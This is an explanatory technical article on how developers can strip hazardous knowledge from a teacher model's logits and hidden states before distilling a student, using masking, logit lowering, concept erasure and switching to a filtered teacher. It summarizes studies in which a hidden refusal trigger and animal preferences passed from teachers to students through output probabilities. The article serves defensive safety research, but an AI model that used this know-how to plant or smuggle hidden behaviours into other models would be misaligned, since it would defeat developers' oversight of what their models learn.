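# Sanitizing a Teacher Model's Logits and Hidden States Before Distillation

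## What a teacher's probabilities and activations pass to a student

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one and costs much less to run. The student can imitate the teacher's text, the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, or the teacher's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its internal layers. Probabilities and activations contain far more information per word than text does, but a developer can proofread only the text and delete what should not be there.

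This matters when the teacher has learned something its developer wants to keep out of the student, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The developer can try to clean the signal before training the student on it, by masking some tokens, erasing directions from the teacher's internal states or switching to a teacher that lacks the knowledge. How thoroughly the developer can clean the signal depends on what it contains.

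### Tokens, logits and soft labels

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of downloadable models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). At every position in a text the model computes one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

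$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. The gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, and a higher temperature moves that ratio closer to 1. Wang and Yoon (2020) explain in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* that a well-trained teacher often puts almost all of its probability on the correct answer, so the label contains little information beyond that answer. Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities large enough for a student to learn from.

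This example uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens and the context "To make the dough rise, add". The training text continues with "yeast". The logits below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them using the formula.

| Token | Teacher's logit | Correct-token label | Soft label, τ = 1 | Soft label, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeast | 5 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.652 |
| soda | 3 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.240 |
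| salt | 1 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.088 |
| gravel | −2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

A student trained on the correct token alone can learn only that "yeast" came next in this one text. The soft label also shows that "soda" would have been a reasonable choice, that "salt" is a kitchen ingredient but less likely here, and that "gravel" does not fit. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), an early application of distillation to language models, makes the general point that some of a model's near-zero probabilities are larger than others and that the differences partly reflect how the model generalizes. This extra information is usually called "dark knowledge".

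### What the student minimizes

In logit distillation the student has to match the teacher's soft label at every position of a text. The standard measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the common form, the forward KL averaged over the $L$ positions of a sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{v}p_{T,k}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{T,k}(v)}{p_{S,k}(v)}$$

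with $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's. The loss reaches zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$, which differs from the KL by a term that the student cannot influence, so training proceeds identically. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions, so that the student's own probabilities weight the disagreement and a token to which the student gives almost no probability contributes almost nothing.

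At temperature 1, the derivative of the forward KL with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is $p_S(v)-p_T(v)$. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25. Training on the correct token lowers the logits of soda, salt and gravel by the same amount, 0.25 times the learning rate. Training on the soft label lowers gravel's logit by 0.25 times the learning rate, salt's by 0.23 and soda's by only 0.13. A single sentence therefore begins to teach the student that soda is closer to yeast than gravel is. With correct tokens alone, the student could begin to learn this only from a text in which soda appeared.

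Feature distillation works on hidden states, the vectors of activations that each layer of the network hands to the next. A typical loss is the squared distance after a projection:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left\lVert W h_{S,k}-h_{T,k}\right\rVert^2$$

where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the hidden states of student and teacher at chosen layers. The matrix $W$, which the developer trains along with the student, converts vectors of the student's width to the teacher's. There are variants. The DistilBERT recipe adds to its soft-label loss a cosine term, which aligns only the directions of the vectors. *OPRD* (2026) describes experiments in which teacher and student share a 28-layer design and a width of 1,536, so the loss can compare their hidden states directly, at all 28 layers.

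The last hidden state and the logits are closely related, because the model computes its logits by multiplying that state by a fixed matrix, the output head. Hidden states from earlier layers are less directly tied to the logits. A hidden state can encode which organism a paragraph is about even where the next token is clearly "the" and the logits don't reveal the organism. No single number in a hidden state corresponds to a word, so the developer has no obvious item to delete.

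### Why filtering the student's text is not enough

Removing hazardous documents from the training text is a sensible way to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge in ordinary training. In distillation, this leaves a second source of information in place. The student also learns from the teacher's scores, which reflect all the text the teacher was trained on.

In the dough example, if the use of soda in baking were the dangerous secret, the developer might delete every document that mentions it. The sentence "To make the dough rise, add yeast" would rightly pass the filter. But a teacher trained on the unfiltered documents still gives "soda" a 12% probability where the sentence has "yeast", and the student learns to do the same. This can happen wherever a permitted text comes near the withheld subject. If a chemistry textbook stops short of a dangerous step, the teacher's distribution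 at that point can still favor the words that begin the step.

Some real training runs combine text filtering with logit distillation. The *Gemma 3* report describes filters that reduce the risk of unsafe utterances and remove sensitive data from the pre-training text. Its next paragraph describes distillation from a teacher's logits but doesn't mention any similar treatment of the logits.

Some developers let the student write the training text, while the teacher only scores it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) calls this on-policy distillation, and notes that the choice of whose text to use is separate from the direction of the KL, although practitioners often pair student-written text with reverse KL. The student writes these contexts during training, so a filter run on the corpus beforehand misses all of them.

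In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared training students on a teacher's written replies with training them on its output distributions, using a harmless trait in place of a hazard. They trained teachers to answer with a fixed refusal whenever certain words appeared in a prompt, and the teachers did so 99 to 100% of the time. They then distilled students on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, with no examples that paired the trigger with the refusal. Students trained on the written replies refused at most 3% of the triggered prompts, while those trained on the output distributions refused between 19% and 85.5%, depending on the model. These figures are for the trigger that transferred best, which was made of words such as "name" and "many" that are common in the distillation text. The behavior transferred through the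 probabilities even though a reviewer reading the replies would have found little to delete.

### What developers keep of the teacher's distribution

The amount of signal to clean varies widely between model families. Google DeepMind trained all Gemma 3 models with distillation. For each token, it samples 256 logits, about 0.1% of the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training procedure similar to Gemma 3's, but its account of pre-training names neither a teacher nor a number of logits. The practice probably continues, but the report doesn't confirm it.

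So few logits are kept to save storage. Gemma 3's largest model trained on 14 trillion tokens. At two bytes per logit, the full scores for that much text would fill about 7 exabytes, while 256 per position need about 7 petabytes plus the space to record which tokens they belong to. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) gives the same reason for Top-K distillation, which keeps only the K highest-scoring tokens at each position. Dropping the rest distorts the label. With K = 2 in the dough example, yeast rises from 0.866 to 0.881, soda rises from 0.117 to 0.119, and salt falls to zero, the same as gravel. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) reports that plain Top-K can make a student worse if K is too small. It proposes sampling randomly from the teacher's distribution instead, which needs only 12 logits per position.

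Neither form of truncation is a safety measure. Soda is still kept at K = 2, and in general truncation keeps the continuations that an unfiltered teacher considers most likely. Sampling also keeps some unlikely ones. If the 256 draws are independent, a token with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about 23% of the positions where it has that probability.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models use logits at a later stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, that first train on text written by larger Qwen3 teachers. The smaller models then write their own answers and adjust their logits toward those of a 32-billion- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. The report does not specify how many logits are used at each position.

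Reports from 2026 show developers using distillation to merge several specialized models into one, and some now use the teachers' full probability distributions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten teachers into a single student, using reverse KL over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. It reports that the less resource-intensive method, which uses only the token the student sampled, gives noisy gradients and often unstable training. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for safety and conversation, and also uses reverse KL over all 152,000 tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the teacher's log probability for each token the student sampled, although its developers had the software for full distributions.

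Instead of storing the teacher's logits, DeepSeek and Reflection save its last hidden state and rebuild the logits from it during training. With the dimensions in the *OPRD* experiments, a vocabulary of 151,000 and a width of 1,536, this takes roughly a hundred times fewer numbers per token. These pipelines therefore use hidden states even though the loss compares only probabilities, and a developer who edited the stored states would also change the rebuilt logits.

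This practice is in some tension with sanitization. Reflection's team limited the student's sampling to the most probable tokens but deliberately did not mask the distributions in the loss to match, because they held that masking would change what the student was supposed to imitate. Masking out a hazard changes this intentionally, so it will probably lower the quality of the signal somewhat.

### Three standards of success

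When a developer cleans a teacher's signal and trains a student on it, whether the cleaning worked depends on how strictly success is defined.

The least demanding standard is that the student cannot answer hazardous questions. For instance, it should do no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of the subject. Such a test is easy to run, and a student that does better than guessing has conclusively failed the standard. A pass is weaker evidence, because the student may refuse to answer questions it could answer, or may have partial knowledge that the test's prompts do not elicit. Such misleading passes are known to occur in models that have undergone unlearning, which is further training to remove a capability.

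A stricter standard is that the student relearns the subject no faster than an oracle. An oracle is a reference model trained on the same data with the hazardous material perfectly removed. In a relearning test, the experimenter fine-tunes both models on the withheld subject and records accuracy as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The student passes if

$$A_{\text{student}}(n)\le A_{\text{oracle}}(n)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } n,$$

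where $\varepsilon$ allows for measurement noise. At $n=0$ this amounts to the question test, with the oracle's score in place of guessing. The comparison is necessary because fast learning by itself proves nothing: an oracle with a good grounding in chemistry will also pick up a missing chapter quickly. Only the student's head start over the oracle counts as leftover knowledge.

The most demanding standard applies to the signal rather than the student. It requires that sanitized logits or hidden states be indistinguishable from those an oracle would produce. Two oracles trained from different random seeds would produce slightly different values, so the sanitized values have to fall within that spread. A crude edit falls outside it. For example, an oracle that was never trained on text about soda in dough would still give the word "soda" a small probability, because soda is found in kitchens,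 so a probability of exactly zero would reveal the edit.

If a signal met this standard, a student trained on it would match an oracle's student on every test, including tests of relearning. The reverse does not hold, because a developer could blank out every label in the flagged contexts, and anyone could spot the blanks, but they would contain nothing about how to carry out the withheld procedure. A recognizable edit is therefore a reason to look further but does not prove a leak.

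### Stand-ins for hazardous knowledge

An oracle requires a second training run and a perfect list of what to leave out. No such list exists for real biological or chemical hazards, and experimenting with the real material is also risky. Many researchers therefore use a harmless stand-in, such as a preference for a certain animal, the answers to a benchmark or a second language. They then know exactly which examples contain the withheld material, so they can build a true oracle, and they can publish everything.

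If a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge leaks from teacher to student, the experiment shows that a route exists. The absence of a leak is harder to interpret because the stand-in may differ in structure from the hazardous knowledge. A preference for an animal slightly changes a few answers. It can pass to a student through apparently unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning, but a long laboratory procedure may not pass the same way. A second language is easy to locate because it mostly has its own words, whereas hazardous biology shares nearly all of its vocabulary with the biology that a student should learn.

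The choice of stand-in can even reverse the result. Besides the refusal trigger, Mansurov and colleagues gave their teachers the answers to GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and distilled on the same ordinary instructions. Students gained an average of 4.8 percentage points whether they learned from the teachers' written replies or their logits, about a seventh of the distance to their teachers' scores. The effect is small, and the students started near the 25% expected from guessing. One student was also trained on replies from a teacher that had never seen the answers. It scored 5 percentage points higher, or ten questions out of 198, when trained on the informed teacher's replies instead. A developer who tested only the refusal trigger would have wrongly concluded that training on text instead of logits also prevents the benchmark answers from leaking.

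## How the three sanitizing operations work

The three sanitizing operations are at different stages of development. Researchers have built versions of all the main logit edits, though usually for other purposes, such as unlearning or keeping obvious clues out of an experiment. The components for sanitizing hidden states exist separately, but the complete procedure is best treated as a proposal. Switching teachers takes only a simple rule, but it requires a second teacher that lacks the knowledge being removed.

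### One distribution, edited four ways

As a harmless example, suppose the student should not learn that a kite festival takes place in the fictional town of Quellmoor. After the words "The kite festival takes place in", the teacher gives Quellmoor a probability of 0.80, York 0.10, Bath 0.06 and Leeds 0.04. For simplicity, these four names are the whole vocabulary and each is a single token. The developer can skip this position, set Quellmoor's probability to zero, drop Quellmoor from the comparison or lower its logit. The last two rows of the table show two ways to lower the logit.

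| Edit | Quellmoor | York | Bath | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Skip the loss at this position | no target | no target | no target | no target |
| Set to zero and renormalize | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Drop from both models' softmax | not compared | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Subtract 3 from the logit | 0.166 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Lower to uniform probability | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.150 |

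None of these edits changes the ratios among the remaining tokens. York is still 1.67 times as likely as Bath wherever there is a target, and such ratios can carry information about the missing token.

### Skipping flagged positions

The bluntest edit is to ignore the teacher wherever a classifier flags the text. If $f_k$ is 1 at a flagged position and 0 elsewhere, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{skip}}=\frac{\sum_k (1-f_k)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{T,k}\,\|\,p_{S,k})}{\sum_k (1-f_k)}$$

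At a skipped position the student learns nothing about Quellmoor, and nothing about York, Bath or Leeds either.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built this edit for ordinary pretraining, where the target is the correct next token instead of a teacher's distribution. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tested two versions, which they call loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves medical words in the context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also skips training on those words, but replaces them with a placeholder token. Loss masking keeps the sentences coherent, but the model may still form useful internal representations of the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

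Distillation adds a complication because the teacher also reads the text. If a sentence includes "Quellmoor, a village on the river" and the developer skips only the position of the village's name, the teacher's soft label after "river" can still favor the name of the river that runs through Quellmoor. Putting a placeholder only in the student's copy wouldn't help, since the teacher would still base its later predictions on the real name. The developer has to flag the whole passage or give both models the placeholder.

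In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) skipped entire passages. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, such as bears, and let the students write the training text. At every step, a word filter excluded from the loss any new passage that named the animal or something associated with it. In one set of runs, the filter discarded about 25% of the passages written by students of biased teachers, compared with about 4% for control students. The discarded share rose during training, probably because the students wrote about the animal more often as they acquired the preference. A rising discard rate may therefore indicate a leak.

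The choice of positions need not depend on the subject. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions masking "divergence tokens" as a proposed defense against subliminal learning. Divergence tokens occur where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations.

### Zeroing and dropping

Zeroing keeps the position and removes only the hazard-linked tokens. If $H$ is the set of those tokens and $m$ is the total probability the teacher gives them, the new target is

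$$\tilde p_T(v)=\begin{cases}0 & v\in H\\[2pt] \dfrac{p_T(v)}{1-m} & v\notin H\end{cases}$$

In the example $m$ is 0.80, so the developer divides the other probabilities by 0.20.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used this edit in an experiment on subliminal learning. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network from four integers, then distilled a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary instructions. Their text filter removed numbers and words related to the task. The teacher could still give probability to the filtered tokens, so they masked any that were among its 32 most likely tokens at each position and renormalized the rest.

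A target probability of zero trains the student to avoid a name even where it fits best. When the target for Quellmoor is zero, the derivative of the forward KL with respect to Quellmoor's logit equals the student's probability of the name. This is always positive, so training keeps lowering the logit until the student almost never names the town there, whereas an oracle would still give the name a small probability.

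If the developer zeroes Quellmoor only in flagged contexts, the student also has to distinguish those contexts from ones where the name is allowed, so it learns something about where the name belongs.

Dropping avoids this. The developer removes the hazard-linked tokens from both models' logits before the softmax, so the student's probabilities also add up to one without them:

$$\tilde p_S(v)=\frac{\exp(z_{S,v})}{\sum_{u\notin H}\exp(z_{S,u})}\qquad v\notin H$$

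Quellmoor's logit does not appear in this loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero. Consider an untrained student that gives each of the four names a probability of 0.25. With zeroing, one training step lowers Quellmoor's logit by 0.25 times the learning rate and raises York's by the same amount. With dropping, the step raises York's logit by 0.17 times the learning rate and leaves Quellmoor's unchanged. A student could give Quellmoor a probability of 0.99 and still have a loss of zero if it divided the remaining 1% among York, Bath and Leeds in the proportions 5:3:2.

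The unconstrained score depends on the rest of the student's training. Logits share most of their weights, so changing York's can also change Quellmoor's. A student that starts from a pretrained model may already have learned about the town, and dropping doesn't remove that knowledge. Many developers also train the student on the correct next token. This raises Quellmoor's score wherever the text names the town and lowers it wherever the text continues with something else, which brings back some of the avoidance.

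Tang and colleagues dropped 43 tokens for ten animals. When teacher and student came from the same base model, this weakened the transfer of a preference for bears but did not end it. They also used dropping to handle different vocabularies when teacher and student came from different model families. They kept only the token numbers that meant the same thing in both vocabularies and cut both models' logits down to that block. They also prevented the student from writing any token outside the block, which is a sensible precaution whenever a student writes its own training text and some of its logits are unconstrained.

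Masking is also used in ordinary distillation. *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to protect student image classifiers from a teacher's mistakes. The method, Refined Logit Distillation, masks the correct class and every class that the teacher ranks at least as high. If the teacher ranks "forest" above "lion" for a photograph of a lion, both classes are masked. The student then matches the teacher on the remaining classes, where "tiger" is still a more plausible answer than an unrelated object. Sun and colleagues note that the student's probabilities for masked classes can diverge entirely from the teacher's. Two further loss terms teach the student the correct class and how confident to be about it.

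On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, one student reached 76.64% accuracy with this method and 73.33% with plain distillation. Not all of that gain comes from masking, but the result shows a developer can remove part of a teacher's distribution without ruining the rest. A developer hiding a hazard would leave out the loss terms that teach the dropped class, so training wouldn't constrain the student's score for that class.

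The choice between zeroing and dropping also depends on the direction of the KL. Reverse KL, which DeepSeek and Reflection use, contains the logarithm of $p_S/p_T$, so the loss is infinite if the teacher's probability is zero and the student's is not. A developer who uses reverse KL has to drop the token or lower its teacher probability to a small positive value.

### Lowering a logit

Lowering a logit leaves the token in the distribution with less probability. Subtracting $\gamma$ multiplies the token's odds against everything else by $e^{-\gamma}$:

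$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=e^{-\gamma}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Quellmoor starts at odds of 4 to 1. Subtracting 3 from its logit multiplies those odds by about 0.05, which gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.17. York becomes the most likely answer at 0.42. The same subtraction has much less effect when the teacher is nearly certain. If Quellmoor had started at 0.999, it would still be at 0.98.

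*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an unlearning method in which the model is its own teacher. The original model computes logits at every position of the text to be forgotten, and the method subtracts $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next. A copy of the model then trains to match the resulting distribution. This target stays fixed, so training has a definite end point. Gradient ascent, an older method, keeps increasing the model's error on the text with no end point, and can wreck the model if training goes on too long.

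Dong and colleagues tested the method on passages that GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, had memorized. Their measure of how much the model reproduces of these passages fell from 0.202 to 0.111 with $\gamma=3$, 0.019 with $\gamma=10$ and 0.013 with $\gamma=30$. Its writing-quality score fell from 0.718 to 0.674, 0.450 and 0.437 at the same settings. Average accuracy on question-answering tests barely changed, so those tests did not detect most of the damage. The small difference between 10 and 30 is unsurprising, because subtracting 10 would already reduce Quellmoor's probability to 0.0002.

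The basic method lowers the logit of every word in the memorized text, including "the" and "of". A variant applies the loss only at nouns and named entities, which a standard grammar parser finds. Dong and colleagues report that this improves the balance between forgetting and fluency. Selecting these words is a rough guess at which ones contain the facts, and it would miss a secret contained in verbs or in the order of steps.

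Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove the need to choose $\gamma$. They set the logit of the unwanted token $h$ to the value that gives it a probability of exactly one divided by the vocabulary size $|V|$, and leave all other logits as they are:

$$\tilde z_h=\log\left(\frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{u\neq h}\exp(z_u)\right)$$

In the four-word example, this gives Quellmoor a probability of 0.25, more than it has after a subtraction of 3. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, it would give about four in a million. The size of the subtraction depends on the token's starting probability, so a token at 0.999 ends up with the same probability as one at 0.80. Unilogit also recomputes the target from the current model at every training step, on the theory that the model moves closer to one that never saw the text. It uses reverse KL, which is possible because no target probability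 is zero. Vasilev and colleagues found that Unilogit balanced forgetting and retained knowledge better than UNDIAL on MUSE-News, an unlearning benchmark made from BBC articles.

They chose the uniform value because it represents complete uncertainty. It is a convenient default but a poor approximation of an oracle, which would give "soda" a probability far above four in a million in the baking example.

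Neither UNDIAL nor Unilogit trains a separate student, and both lower the logit of the token that appears in the unwanted text. A developer who distills on filtered text has to suppress words that appear only in the teacher's distribution, like "soda" in the baking example. To use either method for this, the developer would need a list of hazard-linked tokens or a classifier that can judge words the text doesn't contain.

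Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, subtract a fixed penalty from every token on a list. They do this to make it harder for an attacker to find out which texts were in the training data. They apply the penalty to the student's output after distillation, so the student's weights don't change, and anyone who has the weights can leave the penalty out. Subtracting the same penalty from the teacher's logits before distillation would require only a small code change and would affect what the student learns.

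### Top-K truncation is already an edit

Top-K truncation changes the distribution before any sanitizing starts. With K = 2, renormalization raises the probability of the secret, Quellmoor, from 0.80 to 0.89.

Leaving out the renormalization doesn't help. *Sparse Logit Sampling* derives the gradient for this case. If $s$ is the total probability of the stored tokens, the derivative with respect to the student's logit is

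$$s\,p_S(v)-p_T(v)\quad\text{for stored tokens},\qquad s\,p_S(v)\quad\text{for all others}.$$

Both expressions are zero only when the student assigns probability $p_T(v)/s$ to each stored token $v$ and zero to every other token, so the student still learns the scaled-up distribution. Simple top-K caching is therefore biased. The student becomes too confident in the stored tokens and learns to avoid the rest, including rare words that were correct.

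The distortion was measurable in students with 300 million parameters. Their loss on ordinary text was 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution and 2.81 with no teacher. Truncating the distribution to K = 3 gave a loss of 3.04, which was worse than having no teacher. Even K = 300 gave 2.76, slightly worse than the full distribution. The gap between the students' confidence and their accuracy averaged 10.6% with K = 3 and 0.7% with the full distribution.

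The order of truncation and masking matters. If the developer first stores the top two tokens and then masks Quellmoor, only York remains, and renormalization raises it to 1.00. The student learns with complete certainty that the festival takes place in York. If the developer masks first, the top two are York at 0.63 and Bath at 0.38, so the student still learns something false, but with much less certainty. Tang and colleagues removed their animal tokens before choosing the top K. Dubiński and colleagues masked after choosing the top 32, which leaves more tokens than starting with two but can still leave very few at some positions. If every stored token is on the masking list, there is nothing to renormalize, and the developer has to skip the position.

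The developer can train more gently on masked positions by masking Quellmoor without scaling up the other probabilities. In the same formula, $s$ is then 0.20, so the student still moves toward 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, but the gradient is only a fifth as strong. Positions where the hazard dominated the teacher's prediction therefore count for less. This seems reasonable, because the remaining probabilities reflect the teacher's second choice and are sometimes little more than noise.

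Some repairs for top-K bias would undo a mask. *Sparse Logit Sampling* describes a "ghost token", an extra token that collects all the probability outside the stored list so that the stored tokens keep their true values. If Quellmoor is among the missing tokens, the student learns from the ghost token that something with a probability of 0.80 belongs there. Another repair gives the missing probability to the word that comes next in the text, which would fully restore Quellmoor wherever the text names it. A developer can use the ghost token safely only after masking and renormalizing. The second repair also requires skipping positions where the next word is a masked one.

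### What a list of tokens misses

A real tokenizer would probably split Quellmoor into several tokens, perhaps "Quell" and "moor", which are both ordinary English words. Masking "Quell" everywhere would interfere with sentences about quelling a riot, but masking it only after "takes place in" requires the developer to know every phrase that can come before the name. If a student that writes its own training text happens to produce "Quell", an unmasked teacher will assign "moor" a probability close to 1.

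Tang and colleagues covered singular, plural and capitalized forms, with and without a leading space, but only those that were single tokens. Their text filter also had to handle words that contain an animal's name. Their tokenizer splits "bearish" into "bear" and an ending, so a student that writes about a bearish market is also trained on the "bear" token. They therefore removed words that begin or end with an animal's name and have it as a separate token. Removing every word that contains a name would have gone too far, since "category" and "scatter" both contain "cat".

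A word filter needs a separate entry for each synonym. The filter for bears had 22 words, including "grizzly", "kodiak" and "teddy". The researchers then asked a larger language model to look for references the filter had missed, such as descriptions that never named the animal. It flagged 0.29% of the remaining passages from students of biased teachers and 0.09% of those from control students. Some of the flags will be mistakes, but the difference between the groups shows that even a careful list missed a few real references.

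Dubiński and colleagues used broader rules. For word lists, they allowed only tokens made of letters, commas and spaces. For answers to instructions, they removed every token that contained a digit. In both cases, they also removed tokens containing a word from the task's prompt, a number word such as "seven", or a sign word such as "minus". Such a rule catches "seven" when it is a single token, but not when the tokenizer splits it in two.

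For number sequences, they specified which tokens to permit instead of which to ban, restricting the teacher and the student to the 29 tokens that can occur in a valid sequence. Unlike a list of banned tokens, a list of permitted tokens can't miss synonyms or unusual spellings. This method is practical only for text as limited as number sequences, and it doesn't remove information in the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens.

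Each additional language adds work, because a teacher that has learned a fact in English can often state it in French, which an English list won't block. Even a small amount of leftover information may be enough for a student to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short quotations scattered through English documents.

The hardest tokens to sanitize are harmless in most contexts. A secret recipe might depend on an oven temperature, written in ordinary digits, or on the words "before" and "after". Developers can't mask these tokens in every context. Whether "virus" is a medical or computer security term depends on the rest of the sentence, so Rathi and Radford trained a classifier that reads the words on both sides. It also marks whole phrases, so all three words in "insert the catheter" count as medical. On test documents from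 the web, the classifier scored 0.894 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed flags and false alarms.

That classifier classifies words that are present in a text. In logit distillation, the developer also has to classify the teacher's other candidate tokens, which have no text after them. The developer could insert each of the K candidates into the text and classify it there, but this would require running the classifier K times at every position. A compromise that needs less compute is to flag the whole context and then apply a broad token list inside it.

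### Erasing a concept from hidden states

A token list is useless for hidden states, so the developer has to find the concept from examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label contexts. The teacher reads a sample of text, and a person or classifier marks which positions concern the withheld subject.
2. Fit an eraser. This is a function $r$ that changes hidden states so that the marked and unmarked ones become hard to tell apart, while changing everything else as little as possible. One method, LEACE, computes such a function directly from the labeled examples.
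3. Transform the teacher's activations. During distillation, every hidden state $h_T$ that the student is supposed to copy passes through $r$ first.
4. Match the student to the result.

With the projection $W$ from ordinary feature distillation, the loss in the final step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{erase}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left\lVert W h_{S,k}-r(h_{T,k})\right\rVert^2$$

The developer needs a separate eraser for each layer that the student copies, since the layers don't store a concept in the same way.

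Researchers have trained students to match transformed hidden states, but without using an eraser. In one experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student matched the teacher's last hidden states at only $k$ randomly chosen coordinates, with $k$ varying between runs. Each run used the same mask for teacher and student throughout training. The experiment shows that the software works, but it doesn't test whether erasure would remove a hazard, because random coordinates have no particular connection with a concept.

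A distinction similar to that between zeroing and dropping applies to hidden states. If the developer transforms only the teacher's states, the student has to reproduce vectors that don't vary with the concept. If the developer applies the same transformation to both models, as with the random mask, the loss doesn't depend on the erased directions, so the student can encode anything in them. A trainable $W$ makes this distinction less clear because it can learn to remove the concept when it projects the student's states into the teacher's space. The projected vectors then match the teacher's while the student's own hidden states still contain the concept.

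The developer also has to decide when to apply the eraser. Editing a stored copy of the hidden states is simple, but the teacher has already used the concept to compute its later layers. Editing the states while the teacher is running changes those layers and the logits too. If the pipeline rebuilds the logits from stored states, editing the copy also changes the probabilities of many tokens, including harmless ones, whereas a logit edit affects only the tokens the developer has listed.

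### Switching to a teacher that lacks the knowledge

Switching leaves the distribution of each teacher intact and changes which teacher supplies the student's target. With $p_T$ for the informed teacher, $p_F$ for the filtered teacher and $f_k$ for the flag at position $k$, the student's target is

$$q_k(v)=\begin{cases}p_{T,k}(v) & \text{if } f_k=0\\ p_{F,k}(v) & \text{if } f_k=1\end{cases}$$

The student then minimizes the usual KL divergence from $q_k$. In an invented example, a filtered teacher that had never read about the kite festival might give Quellmoor 0.01, York 0.39, Bath 0.33 and Leeds 0.27. The advantage over masking is that none of the informed teacher's probabilities remain at this position, so York is now 1.2 times as likely as Bath instead of 1.67 times. We would also expect an oracle to give Quellmoor a small value. However, if the filtered teacher is an unlearned model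 that retains traces of the subject, those traces pass to the student.

Unilogit's training objective has a switch of this kind. The target is the current model's edited distribution for examples to be forgotten and the original model's distribution for examples to be retained. The examples are already sorted into these two sets, so it needs no classifier to choose the target, and the alternative target is an edited distribution instead of a second teacher's.

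A developer could also use the filtered teacher for the entire text, which would make flags unnecessary. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which students distilled from an unlearned model matched a model trained only on harmless data. A developer might still switch between teachers because the informed teacher may be better at everything else. But then, whenever a flag is missed, the student receives the informed teacher's unedited prediction.

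A soft label at position $k$ reveals what the teacher expects next, so the flag has to be on before the first hazardous token. A classifier that detects only the token itself turns the flag on one step late. In the baking example it would never turn the flag on, because the text continues with "yeast" instead of a hazardous token. Flagging a margin before each suspicious passage helps with the delay, but not when the text contains no suspicious passage to detect. The developer could instead compare the two teachers and switch wherever they disagree strongly, which requires running both on all the text.

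Blending the teachers according to the classifier's confidence leaks some of the unfiltered teacher's probability into the student's target. If the classifier is 90% confident, the target for Quellmoor would be one tenth of 0.80 plus nine tenths of 0.01, or 0.089, which is almost nine times the filtered teacher's probability. A hard switch with a low threshold avoids this leak, though it sends more harmless text to the weaker teacher.

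## What mathematics says about edited logits

A student cannot learn more about a hazard from the teacher's signal than the signal contains. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality. Let $Z$ be the hazardous knowledge, $\tilde T$ the sanitized signal and $S$ the trained student. If the hazard can reach the student only through $\tilde T$, then

$$I(Z;S)\le I(Z;\tilde T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the sanitized signal is independent of the hazardous knowledge, the right-hand side is zero. The student then learns nothing about the hazard, however large it is and however long it trains.

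Suppose the kite festival is equally likely to be in Quellmoor, York, Bath or Leeds, so the answer contains two bits of information. If the developer deletes only the true town's score, the gap reveals both bits. If the developer deletes all four towns' scores whichever town is right, the gap reveals nothing, and any remaining information must be in the scores of other tokens. A teacher that was never trained on text about the festival produces a signal with zero bits about it.

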